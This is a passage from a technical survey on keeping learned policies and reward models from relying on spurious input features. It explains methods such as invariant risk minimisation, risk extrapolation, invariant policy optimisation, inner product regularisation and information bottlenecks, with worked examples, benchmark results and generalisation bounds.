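- It subtracts a small amount from r₁ − r₂ when two responses have similar shortcut features. The reward model then has to separate them more clearly by their other qualities.

The second change is probably minor, because it subtracts at most 0.1, which alters a pair's influence on training by about a tenth at most.

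Training the reward model is supervised learning, although its scores later serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better response, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 83.6 for ordinary training of the same base model and 87.0 for the best earlier method. It also had the highest average on the harder RM-Bench, at 71.0 against 70.1, but on that benchmark's hardest questions it scored 46.9, while another reward model scored 53.0.

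PRISM's reward was almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. Policies that used this reward gave responses of moderate length and won more comparisons against GPT-4 than policies that used the other reward models tested.

The designer still has to decide what counts as a shortcut. PRISM relies on another language model to rate features such as sycophancy, so errors in those ratings affect the penalty. Ye and colleagues' list of features also includes helpfulness, which people presumably want, so a reward uncorrelated with it would be a poor guide for training.

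## Learning which inputs to ignore

Most of the feature penalties described so far require a designer who can name the misleading input, or at least label the tasks it might reveal. Otherwise, the training method has to identify the input from the data. One approach compares several training environments and penalises relations that change between them. Another, inner product regularisation, compares the policy's responses in different states.

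### Comparing training environments

Suppose a car learns how hard to brake from recordings of human drivers. The right braking force is y = x₁ + n, where x₁ is the need to brake that the camera detects and n is whatever only the driver noticed. A dashboard light displays x₂, which is the driver's braking force plus an error of variance v. If x₁ and n each have a variance of 1, the policy αx₁ + βx₂ has a mean squared error of

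(α + β − 1)² + (1 − β)² + vβ²

Half the recordings come from a car with an accurate light (v = 0.5) and half from a car with a less accurate one (v = 1.5). Ordinary training on the combined data gives a policy with α = β = 0.5. The table compares this policy with one that ignores the light.

| Policy | Error, first car | Error, second car | Error with a faulty light (v = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
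| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring the light makes the policy worse on both training cars, so ordinary training will not produce a policy that ignores it. But the light's relation to the right action differs between the cars, while x₁'s relation to it is the same in both. Methods based on invariance use this difference to identify which input to ignore.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the best-known of them, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. It seeks features from which one predictor is optimal in every environment at once. The practical version, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give it, is

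total loss = Σₑ [Lₑ(f) + λ (d/dw Lₑ(wf) at w = 1)²]

where Lₑ is the average loss in environment e and w multiplies the output of the model f. Training never changes w. The derivative tests whether a slightly larger or smaller output would suit that environment better. For the ordinary braking policy, the derivative is −0.25 on the first car and +0.25 on the second. They cancel in the combined data, but their squares do not. With β = 0 and α = 1, both derivatives are zero.

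Grunenwald and colleagues tested this penalty on text classifiers. In one set-up, they inserted words that agreed with the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but always disagreed with it in the test. Across three kinds of shortcut and three datasets, the penalty lowered accuracy under training conditions by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points and raised it under the reversed shortcut by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The experiments used supervised learning, and they trained only a final linear layer, which makes it hard for the model to memorise its training data.

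### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) compares the losses themselves. Its simpler version adds their variance as a penalty:

total loss = Σₑ Lₑ + λ Var(L₁, …, L_m)

A second version minimises a weighted sum of the losses in which every environment except the one with the highest loss can have a negative weight. In both versions, training may raise the loss in an easy environment to match the loss in a hard one.

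In the braking example, the two losses differ by β², so they are equal only when β, the weight on the light, is 0. Bringing β close to 0 takes a large coefficient λ, because the variance of the losses is β⁴/4, which shrinks quickly as β does. With λ at 100, β falls only from 0.5 to 0.27, and with λ at 10,000 it falls to 0.07.

Equalising the losses can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose both lights are equally accurate but one driver notices more than the other, so the variance of n differs between the cars. The second term of the error, (1 − β)², is now multiplied by that variance. The losses are then equal only if β = 1, which makes the policy rely entirely on the light. Invariant risk minimisation did much better than risk extrapolation in the researchers' tests of this kind.

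Risk extrapolation was also tested in reinforcement learning, using SAC on simulated control tasks. The observation contained a noisy version of the state plus exact copies of one or two state variables. The scale of these copies was unreliable, because they were multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. Over ten runs on each of two tasks, risk extrapolation earned higher returns than invariant risk minimisation or ordinary training.

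Risk extrapolation's results depend heavily on the choice of settings. On images of digits whose colour was a misleading cue, it reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training, but it used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on the test data. When researchers chose settings using only the training environments, on four datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, its accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training. The timing of the penalty also matters. The model learns to give the same output for everything if the penalty becomes strong too early. If it becomes strong too late, the network may already have memorised its training data, and all the losses are then close to zero and nearly equal.

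### Invariant policy optimisation

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the same principle to returns. Their method, IPO, splits the policy into a representation Φ, which converts the observation into features, and a function π, which converts the features into an action. The objective is

maximise Σ_d R_d(π∘Φ), where π must also maximise R_d(π∘Φ) for each d separately

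Here R_d is the return in training domain d. The braking example illustrates the constraint. If Φ keeps the light, the best β is 0.67 for the first car and 0.4 for the second, so no single π is best for both. If Φ removes the light, α = 1 is the best policy for both cars.

Solving this directly is hard, so Sonar and colleagues turn it into a game. Each domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them. PPO updates one domain's policy at a time to raise the return of the average in that domain, while the others stay fixed. Under some technical conditions, the points where no change to a single domain's policy would raise the return in that domain are the invariant policies. The researchers usually left Φ as the unaltered observation and found little benefit in training it.

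In a small grid world, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. IPO and PPO both earned 0.94 in training. With grey keys, IPO averaged 0.85 and PPO 0.80. IPO's results also varied much less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.12 for PPO.

In a second task, a simulated robot learned to open doors with a hook, training on hinges with friction of 0 and 0.1. With friction of 1.5, IPO succeeded 81.0% of the time and PPO 78.2%, a small difference given standard deviations of about 13 points. The learned behaviour differed more clearly. IPO hooked the handle in all five training runs, while in three runs PPO pushed with the outside of the hook, a method that works less reliably on stiff hinges.

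*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) instead uses statistical tests on data from several environments to list the variables that affect the reward, directly or through other variables. A designer could then mask all other inputs. The tests assume linear relations and inputs that are already separated into variables, so the paper also proposes a gradient-based version that learns its own features.

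### Matching states that call for the same behaviour

Another way to use several environments is to work out which of their states call for the same behaviour, and train the policy to represent those states alike. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the policy similarity metric. When the environment has no randomness, it is

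d(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ d(x′, y′)

where π* is the best policy in each environment, D measures the difference between its actions in states x and y, and x′ and y′ are the states that follow. The distance is zero only if the best actions agree now and at every later step. In random environments, the second term compares the distributions of next states.

The main example is a game in which the agent runs right and must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. Suppose the best policy jumps after two more steps from state x but after three from state y. The best actions agree for two steps, differ for two and then agree again. With D equal to 1 when the actions differ and γ at 0.99, the metric distance between x and y is 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 1.95. Two states that are equally far from their obstacles have a metric distance of zero, however different their screens look.

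Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if an agent in a new environment copies the best action from the most similar known state, the discounted sum of its differences from the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the metric distance. That factor is 199 when γ is 0.99, so the bound is useful only for very close matches.

During training, they add a loss that makes each state's features similar to those of its best match in another environment and different from those of other states. The agents trained on 18 versions of the jumping game, which differed in obstacle position and floor height, and were tested on 268 new ones. In the main split, agents trained with this loss solved 33.6% of the new versions, compared with 17.8% for conventional regularisation. Agents trained with random image alterations alone solved 50.7%, and those trained with both solved 87.0%.

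A variant of the game shows why what to ignore should depend on the task. The agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The image alterations randomise colours, so they hid the information the agent needed to tell the obstacles apart, and it solved only 6.2% of new red versions. With the similarity loss and no alterations, it solved 37.9%.

On six control tasks with videos playing in the background, agents trained with only two videos had an average return of 739 on unseen videos with the loss, up from 679 without it. The main drawback is that the metric requires a good policy for every training environment before the final training. For the video tasks, the researchers took these policies from earlier training runs. In the jumping game, the method still worked well when these policies chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time.

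### A linear test with distractors

Researchers have compared several of these ideas on a linear control task from Song and colleagues' work on observational overfitting. The agent must use a linear policy to bring a 20-dimensional state to zero at low cost. Its observation contains 20 useful inputs and hundreds or thousands of distractors, whose relation to the state changes from one environment to the next.

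Sonar and colleagues found that IPO did better than ordinary training here. With 1,000 distractors and two training domains, the cost in a new domain was 97.7 for ordinary gradient descent, 86.2 for an overparametrised policy (one with an extra linear layer, which tends to favour simpler solutions) and 78.8 for IPO. A policy given the true state had a cost of 32.1. With ten training domains, IPO's cost fell to 43.2.

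Agarwal and colleagues made the task harder by shrinking the useful inputs to a tenth of their size, so that a policy needs weights ten times as large to use them. They trained on two environments and reported the cost above that of a policy that sees the true state:

| Method | 500 distractors | 1,000 distractors | 10,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overparametrised policy | 25.8 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
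| IPO | 32.6 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| L1 sparsity penalty | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Policy similarity | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, which usually drives many of them to zero. It seems a natural choice because the ideal policy gives every distractor a weight of zero, but it may have removed the useful weights as well. Its score was 28.2, and under Sonar and colleagues' cost formula, with starting states of unit variance, a policy that never acts would also have a cost 28.2 higher than the best one. However, Agarwal and colleagues report that every method solved the training environments. By this comparison, the overparametrised policy and IPO did little better than never acting, and IPO did worse with 500 distractors.

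Agarwal and colleagues attribute IPO's failure to the number of distractors. With so many, a policy can use them to act optimally in both training environments, so the invariance constraint cannot rule it out. Risk extrapolation has the same weakness once a network memorises its data, and this weakness is serious for large networks.

The similarity method had an advantage over the others because it used the metric to pair observations from the two environments that came from the same true state. It then penalised the squared difference between their features. The observations in each pair differ only in their distractors, so this is much like a counterfactual-pair penalty with automatically chosen pairs. The result shows how valuable such pairs are, but this test did not use the contrastive loss from the jumping game.

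### Correlations that never vary

Comparing environments cannot expose a correlation that is the same in all of them. If both cars have lights with v = 1, ordinary training again gives α = β = 0.5. The losses are equal at 0.5 and both derivatives are zero, so neither penalty changes the policy, even though the policy will fail when the light fails. Splitting one car's recordings into two random halves has the same result.

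The designer therefore has to supply environments in which the misleading relation changes but the right action does not. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from invariant risk minimisation when the environments were simply different genres of text, but more when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The designer may need to suspect which feature is spurious to choose the environments well, even though the algorithm does not have to be told.

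Suau found that advantage weighting can weaken an agent's false correlations. It needs neither a named feature nor separate environments, but it too requires at least occasional exceptions to those correlations in the training data.

### Inner product regularisation

Christie and colleagues look for consistency between states instead of environments. In the coffee-machine task, if the banana's position does not affect the robot's action in one state, it should not affect the action in a similar state either. Their method, inner product regularisation (InneR), penalises policies that ignore different directions of change in similar states.

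For a state s, the method uses the matrix

A(s) = J(s)ᵀ M J(s)

where J is the policy Jacobian and M sets how much each action component counts. By default, M counts them all equally. A small change Δ in the observation changes the action by a squared distance of about ΔᵀA(s)Δ. For a policy that outputs a distribution, the Fisher information matrix takes the place of A.

With n inputs and m action components, a policy ignores at least n − m independent directions in any state. Averaging A over a group of states shows whether these directions are the same across the group. A direction has an eigenvalue of zero in the average only if the policy ignores it in every state of the group. So the smallest n − m eigenvalues of the average are all zero when the states share n − m ignored directions, and they grow as the ignored directions differ more between states.

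The penalty for one group is the share of the eigenvalue total that belongs to these directions:

(e_{m+1} + … + e_n) / (e₁ + … + e_n)

with the eigenvalues in order from largest to smallest. It lies between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the Jacobian, and training treats the denominator as a constant. Without this precaution, training could lower the ratio by inflating the largest eigenvalues.

#### Two states and one action

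In the drone example, the Jacobian lists the response to height first and to the lamp second. Each group contains two states, and the penalty applies to the smaller eigenvalue of the average. The last column gives the average squared size of the Jacobian, which a norm penalty would reduce.

| Jacobian in state 1 | Jacobian in state 2 | Eigenvalues of the average | InneR penalty | Average squared size |
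|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 0] | [5, 0] | 17 and 0 | 0 | 17 |
| [3, 0] | [0, 3] | 4.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| [3, 4] | [3, −4] | 16 and 9 | 0.36 | 25 |
| [0, 7] | [0, 7] | 49 and 0 | 0 | 49 |

In the first row, the drone responds only to height in both states. InneR adds no penalty, even though the strength of the response differs between the states. In the second row, the drone responds to height in one state and to the lamp in the other, which gives the highest possible InneR penalty for two inputs. A norm penalty would instead penalise the first policy more, because its Jacobians are larger.

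The last two rows show that InneR does not always penalise reliance on the lamp. In the third row, the smaller eigenvalue belongs to height, so the penalty reduces the response to height and leaves the response to the lamp unchanged. In the fourth, the drone relies entirely on the lamp in both states, so the penalty is zero. InneR encourages consistency, and the task loss has to determine which inputs the policy uses consistently. If the lamp matched height perfectly throughout training, InneR would not favour either input.

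#### Grouping the states

The inputs that matter can change during a task. A robot stacking one block on another can ignore the second block until it has picked up the first. Averaging over the whole dataset would penalise this sensible change, so InneR forms small groups. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Calculate J and A for every state in the batch.
2. For each state, find the states whose Jacobians respond to the most similar directions. The group usually has eight members, including the state itself.
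3. Average A over the group and calculate the penalty from its eigenvalues.
4. Average the penalties over the batch, multiply by a coefficient and add the result to the imitation loss.

Similarity here depends only on which directions affect the action, so two states can belong to the same group even if they look different. The groups change as the policy learns. If the penalty coefficient is too large, the penalty dominates before the policy has learned which directions matter, and the policy can end up ignoring the same directions in every state.

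#### Simulated tests

In the first experiment, a point had to move to one of two goals, and one input indicated which. The state had 16 inputs, three of them irrelevant. The irrelevant inputs had a 0.9 correlation with the correct goal during training and none during testing. After 400 demonstrations, an ordinary network finished an average of 7.0 units from the goal, while the same network with InneR finished 3.2 units away. For a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, InneR reduced the error from 5.2 to 2.7.

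The norm penalties made both policies worse than plain imitation. Christie and colleagues tried the squared Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the Jacobian's singular values. Larger coefficients increased the error. In a simpler version of the task, these penalties also made the ignored directions less consistent between states. The small groups matter, since treating the whole batch as one group gave the ordinary network the largest error of all.

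A simulated drone-landing task gave a similar result. During training, a false landing target had a 0.9 correlation with the real one. When the correlation disappeared, InneR raised successful landings from 77.0% to 88.4% for the ordinary network and from 59.4% to 76.6% for the diffusion policy. The norm penalties again did worse than no penalty.

In both tests, the policy had some evidence against the shortcut, because a correlation of 0.9 is imperfect and the true goal was always visible. InneR also helped less in some other conditions. When the drone's state included the positions of three other drones, the diffusion policy landed the drone 80.9% of the time with InneR and 82.2% without it.

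#### Tests on a robot arm

Christie and colleagues trained diffusion policies on a real robot arm to close a coffee maker, stack two cubes and push a pot. The state contained the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects and, in some trials, of an apple, an orange and a banana. The table gives the average success rate over the three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

| Method | No distractors | Three distractors |
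|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 73.3% | 18.3% |
| InneR | 75.0% | 56.7% |

Policies trained with the nuclear-norm penalty succeeded only 25.0% of the time even without distractors, and never stacked the cubes. On two of the three tasks, they responded much less to both the fruit and the objects that mattered.

InneR had a smaller effect on sensitivity than on success. Moving a piece of fruit changed the robot's action 15–19% less than under plain imitation, while the response to the relevant objects changed by at most 13%. These measurements used one-centimetre displacements in states from the trials, so they may miss some of what made the plain policies fail.

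With 16 inputs, InneR made training take 6.5 times as long for an ordinary network and 5 times as long for a diffusion policy. The added time grows with the number of inputs, and Christie and colleagues have not tried InneR on images.

All of these experiments used imitation learning, and InneR is untested as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Its formula needs only the policy's Jacobian or Fisher information matrix, so an engineer could add it to an actor loss. But the results against norm penalties may not carry over, because those policies learned from fixed demonstrations, whereas a reinforcement learning agent collects new data as its behaviour changes. Xie and colleagues also obtained smooth, capable policies with a Frobenius-norm penalty in reinforcement learning.

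## Limiting the information a policy takes from its input

InneR and the methods that compare environments are designed to identify which inputs a policy should ignore. Another approach penalises every use of the observation, without singling out any input, so training keeps only the information that improves the return by more than the penalty.

### The information bottleneck

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, applied this idea to PPO. An encoder network converts the state s into a list of features, z, and adds random noise to them. The policy then chooses its action from z alone. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the loss is

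average of −A(s, a) log π(a|z) + λ × average of KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z))

The first term is the task loss, where A(s, a) is the advantage of action a. The second term penalises the KL divergence between p(z|s), the distribution of the noisy features z in state s, and q(z), a fixed reference that is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features followed q(z) in every state, the penalty would be zero, but z would contain no information about the state. The encoder can make z informative only by giving different states different distributions, which raises the penalty. Averaged over states, the KL divergence is at least the mutual information between s and z, which measures how much information z contains about s.

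Igl and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help most early in training, when the agent has seen little beyond its starting states and accidental correlations are common. They first tried it on a classification problem in which each training example contained two patterns that revealed its class, only one of which still did so in the test. Every network fitted the training data perfectly, but the one with the bottleneck relied more on the pattern that remained predictive, especially when it had few training examples.

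### The price of one binary feature

The T-Maze shows how the price works if the two signal colours are equally likely. Suppose the policy picks the correct goal, which earns +1 instead of −1, with probability p. Ignoring the cost of each step, its average return is 2p − 1, and it uses

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

units of information about the signal. This is zero for a guess (p = 0.5) and ln 2, about 0.69, for a policy that is always right. The return minus λ times the information is highest when p = 1/(1 + e^(−2/λ)).

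| λ | Correct goal | Average return | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.005 |

As the penalty weight λ increases, the policy gradually stops using the signal. If the signal had no effect on the reward, any positive λ would make the policy ignore it.

The bottleneck does not, however, favour the signal over a perfect copy of it. The two inputs carry the same information, so the penalty is 0.69 whether the policy uses the signal, the copy or both.

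The bottleneck has an advantage over a weight penalty when one input is an imperfect copy of another. In an earlier example, the right action was x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with it. A uniform weight penalty with λ = 0.1 gave x₂ a weight of 0.225. Igl and colleagues note that their bottleneck reduces to a squared penalty on the features when training ignores the noise. If we instead penalise the average of z² with the same λ, where the feature z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is also the action, the best choice is z = x₁/1.1, which ignores x₂.

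### Why noise disturbs reinforcement learning

The bottleneck is one of several regularisers that add noise to a network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Batch normalisation also adds noise, because it rescales a layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch, so the result for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch.

In supervised learning, this noise does not affect which examples the network sees. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, and Igl and colleagues identify three ways in which noise can interfere:

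- It can cause bad actions while the agent is collecting experience. If one of them ends the episode, the agent never sees the later rewards.
- It distorts PPO's comparison of the new policy with the one that collected the data. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.3 when the agent took it. During the update, dropout removes different units and the probability comes out as 0.6. The ratio is 2, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although no weight has changed.
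- It makes the critic's estimates vary, which adds noise to the updates of both networks.

Their remedy, selective noise injection, uses noise only where it can regularise the policy. The agent collects experience with the noise switched off, and the critic also works without it. The policy update then mixes two gradients calculated from the same data:

update = m × gradient of the noise-free policy + (1 − m) × gradient of the noisy policy

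The first gradient keeps the probability ratios stable, and the second provides the regularisation. For the bottleneck, switching off the noise means using the average features instead of a random sample. For dropout, it means keeping the same selection of units while the agent collects data and learns from it.

### Results in Multiroom and CoinRun

Multiroom is a grid world in which the agent passes through one to three rooms, opening doors on the way to a goal. The layout changes every episode, so the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Agents trained with the bottleneck and selective noise injection solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Agents trained with other regularisers solved fewer than 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. These figures are averages over 30 training runs.

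In CoinRun, Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the agents used a weight penalty and random image alterations. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered the test return, even though the best earlier agent had used batch normalisation. Adding the bottleneck with selective noise injection raised it, and an equal mix of the noisy and noise-free gradients worked better than the noise-free gradient alone. Each result comes from only three training runs.

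Without the weight penalty and image alterations, agents learned faster with the bottleneck than without it, but their test return eventually fell. Igl and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck helps agents find more general features early on, but that they later overfit to the training levels.

Its benefits also varied widely between games. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, list its test returns on all 16 Procgen games after training on 200 levels. It beat plain PPO on five games, including Maze (10.0 against 5.1), and did worse on the other 11, including the shooting game StarPilot (4.9 against 36.1).

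### Weight penalties and dropout

The simplest way to limit a network is to penalise the sum of its squared weights, known as an L2 penalty or weight decay. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested this together with dropout by training DQN agents on the default modes of Atari games and evaluating them on the games' other modes without further training.

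| Game and mode | No regularisation | Dropout and L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, default | 31.4 | 25.9 |
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Breakout, default | 72.5 | 34.1 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 |
| Space Invaders, default | 698.8 | 623.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 |

Regularisation raised the average score in seven of the nine new modes but lowered it in the default mode of all four games. The Freeway results may be optimistic, because Farebrother and colleagues used that game to choose the settings, partly based on performance in the new modes. Agents that learned a new mode from scratch still did better in seven of the nine.

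Regularisation helped more when the agents could continue learning. After another 50 million frames in the new mode, agents that had started with regularisation scored higher in all nine modes than those that had started without it. In one mode of the maze game Hero, they scored 4,105 compared with 497. This is evidence of more reusable features, but it doesn't measure how well the agents generalise without further learning.

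*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared six regularisers on nine simulated robot tasks with four algorithms. A regulariser counted as helpful if the average return with it, minus one standard deviation, was higher than the average without it, and as harmful if the average return with it, plus one standard deviation, was lower than the average without it.

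| Regulariser | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 52.8% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus | 44.4% | 0% |
| L1 penalty | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| Limit on each weight | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| Dropout | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Batch normalisation | 13.9% | 66.7% |

Almost all the harm from dropout and batch normalisation occurred with algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data, such as PPO. With SAC, which reuses old data, both often helped. This fits the explanation by Igl and colleagues, since the networks collected data without noise but had noise during updates. Dropout did not work with TRPO, because changing the active units altered the policy by more than the algorithm allows in one update.

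Liu and colleagues also found that penalising the policy's weights was usually enough, and that penalising the critic's weights rarely helped. Their comparison somewhat favours regularisation, because they tuned its strength but mostly left the baseline's settings unchanged. They tested agents in the training environment, so the results concern learning rather than generalisation.

Moure, Cheng and colleagues, in *Regularized Parameter Uncertainty for Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did test generalisation to changed physics. They trained PPO agents on one version of each task, then varied properties such as the length of a pole or the friction of the ground. They also introduced a method that limits the precision of the network's weights. Each weight is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, from which the program draws a new value at every time step. The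 penalty is

sum over weights of max(|μ|/σ − 10, 0)²

A large weight must therefore also be a noisy one. The table gives average scores over all the altered versions.

| Method | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Four-legged robot | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 161 | 671 | 213 |
| Dropout | 598 | 149 | 714 | 181 |
| Weight penalty | 643 | 214 | 702 | 211 |
| Entropy bonus | 662 | 145 | 540 | 301 |
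| Information bottleneck | 623 | 303 | 716 | 255 |
| Limited weight precision | 670 | 422 | 750 | 311 |

The bottleneck improved all four scores, in contrast to its results on Procgen. Dropout helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. Limiting the weights' precision did best on all four tasks, and Moure and colleagues report that only this policy transferred successfully to a physical cart-pole. Its average reward there was only slightly higher than the best alternative's, but it balanced the pole more often.

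### Swapping neighbouring features

Bertoin and Rachelson's method, CLOP, randomly shifts the positions of image features during training. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid in which each cell holds a list of features for one part of the picture. CLOP visits the cells in random order and, with a set probability, swaps a cell's whole list with a neighbour's. Objects stay recognisable but shift slightly. The policy has to choose actions that work despite these shifts, which makes it harder to memorise exact scenes. The critic receives the unshuffled features.

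On Procgen, with 200 training levels, CLOP had a higher test return than plain PPO in 13 of the 16 games. In BigFish, the test return was 19.2 with CLOP and 4.3 with PPO. In seven games, CLOP had the highest test return of the eight methods compared. The generalisation gap shrank in all but one game, by about 28% on average. But in Plunder, the gap halved because the training return fell more than the test return, which fell by 11%.

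Swapping neighbouring cells does not affect a feature that is the same throughout the input. If the background is red whenever the agent should go right, swapping its cells leaves it red, so the policy can still rely on the colour.

*Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent instead of noise on Procgen. Two PPO agents each collect their own data, and a KL penalty discourages them from acting differently on the same observations. The hope is that a shortcut that works in one agent's data will fail in the other's. The agents trained on 500 levels at the hard setting, so the scores are not comparable with those for CLOP. The test return rose from 0.26 to 16.1 on BigFish with the best of three coefficients, and from 4.0 to 11.3 on FruitBot. Doubling the ordinary agent's network, batch size and experience did not match these gains.

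Xie and colleagues also froze the trained image encoders and trained a new policy on top of each. On FruitBot, the new policy's test return was 11.2 with the encoder from paired training and −0.4 with the ordinary one. This suggests that paired training improves the features themselves. However, both agents play the same 500 levels, so the second agent provides no evidence against a correlation that holds in all of them.

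### What theory says about smoothness

Several proofs connect regularisation with the gap between training and test return. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, study environments whose random numbers can all be drawn before an episode begins. The next state is then a fixed function of the current state, the action and those numbers, so changing the policy does not change the numbers' distribution.

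They assume that this function, the policy and the reward all have finite Lipschitz constants. Let L_s and L_a be the constants of the next state with respect to the current state and the action, L_π the policy's constant and L_r the reward's. If the starting state in the test differs from the one in training by at most ε, the expected return changes by at most

L_r ε × sum over t of γᵗνᵗ, where ν = L_s + L_a L_π

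A smoother policy has a smaller L_π, which lowers ν and tightens the bound. If the dynamics also change, a new error enters at every step and the bound grows faster. The full theorem adds terms to account for training on a limited number of episodes, n, and these terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same technique to visual tasks with distractors in the test environment.

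The bound can be very pessimistic because it doesn't account for the direction of the policy's response. Suppose a drone is x below its target height, its thrust is a = 5x, and each unit of thrust reduces the error by 0.1. After one step, the error halves to x − 0.5x = 0.5x. But the formula gives ν = 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, which allows errors to grow by half at each step. A drone that doesn't respond to the error has ν = 1, so it gets a better bound even though it never corrects its height.

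Wang and colleagues' simulations support the direction of the theory's prediction, but the effect was weak. As they smoothed the policy, an estimate of its Lipschitz constant fell 67-fold, while the gap between training and test reward fell only from 0.554 to 0.471. (Their table shows this trend, but their text describes the opposite one.) Changes in the dynamics widened the gap far more than changes in the starting state. As the size of the change rose from 1 to 1,000, the gap rose from 11 to 73,300 for the dynamics, but only from 0.48 to 0.53 for the starting state.

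Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, study an agent that trains on N tasks drawn at random from a distribution and is tested on another task from the same distribution. They penalise the size of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest when all actions are equally likely. The penalty therefore resembles an entropy bonus and does not directly limit the policy's sensitivity to its inputs.

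They prove that with this penalty, leaving out one training task has little effect on the learned policy's performance. This property, called stability, limits how much the policy can overfit to any single task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost exceeds that of the best possible policy by at most

2λT + 2κ/(λN) + (4κ/λ + 3CT) √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where κ = 2D²C²T²|A|

Here T is the number of steps, C is the highest cost per step and |A| is the number of actions. The first term is the loss in performance caused by the penalty itself. The constant D limits how much more likely any history of states, actions and costs can be in one task than in another under the same policy. Tamar and colleagues need this assumption because training cannot guarantee good behaviour in situations it could never produce.

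D can grow exponentially with episode length, but the bound is loose even when D is 1, its lowest possible value. With ten steps, four actions, costs of at most 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 24 million training tasks before the bound falls below 10, the highest cost any policy could incur. A second version of the bound avoids D when the number of possible tasks is finite, but it becomes weak if any task is rare.

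Xie and colleagues' bound deals more directly with irrelevant features. It assumes that training and test environments share the same underlying task and differ only in appearance. They define R as the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for the same state in two different appearances, and prove a lower bound on the test return that rises as R falls. The bound also subtracts 2r(1 − Z)/(1 − γ), where r is the largest absolute reward and Z is the share of possible appearances that training covers. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and training covers almost none of the possible appearances, this term is about 200, the full range of possible returns.

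### When a correlation reverses

These bounds are least informative when a correlation in the training data reverses. In the earlier example, the right action is x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ during training but has the opposite sign afterwards. A policy that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ have the same training return and the same Lipschitz constant, 1, so Wang and colleagues' bound is the same for both, although only the first still works after the reversal. A policy that weights x₁ and x₂ equally also fails after the reversal, but its Lipschitz constant is lower, 0.71, so its bound is better.

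The bound still holds, but it allows a large loss. When x₁ is 1, the reversal moves x₂ from 1 to −1, a change of 2. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore allows the action to change by up to 2. The second policy's action changes by 2, while the first policy's does not change.

Tamar and colleagues' assumption fails here because observations in which x₂ is the opposite of x₁ have zero probability in training, which makes D infinite. Even if one task in a thousand had the reversed correlation, a policy that failed on those tasks would lose little on average. A low average loss would therefore be almost no evidence of how well a robot would perform if it faced only reversed cases after training.

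Xie and colleagues' R does distinguish between the two policies, since the first has an R of zero. But calculating R requires observations in which x₂ changes while the underlying state stays the same, and the training data contain none. A designer would have to supply them, for example as counterfactual pairs.

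## What smoothing costs in task performance

Whether smoothing lowers the return depends on how sharply the task requires the policy to react and how training limits its sensitivity.

### When the best action jumps

Suppose a robot is driving towards a post. Its observation x is its sideways position in metres relative to the post's centre line, and its action is a sideways velocity between −1 and +1 metres per second. The best policy moves left at full speed when x is negative and right at full speed when x is positive, so its action jumps from −1 to +1 at the centre line.

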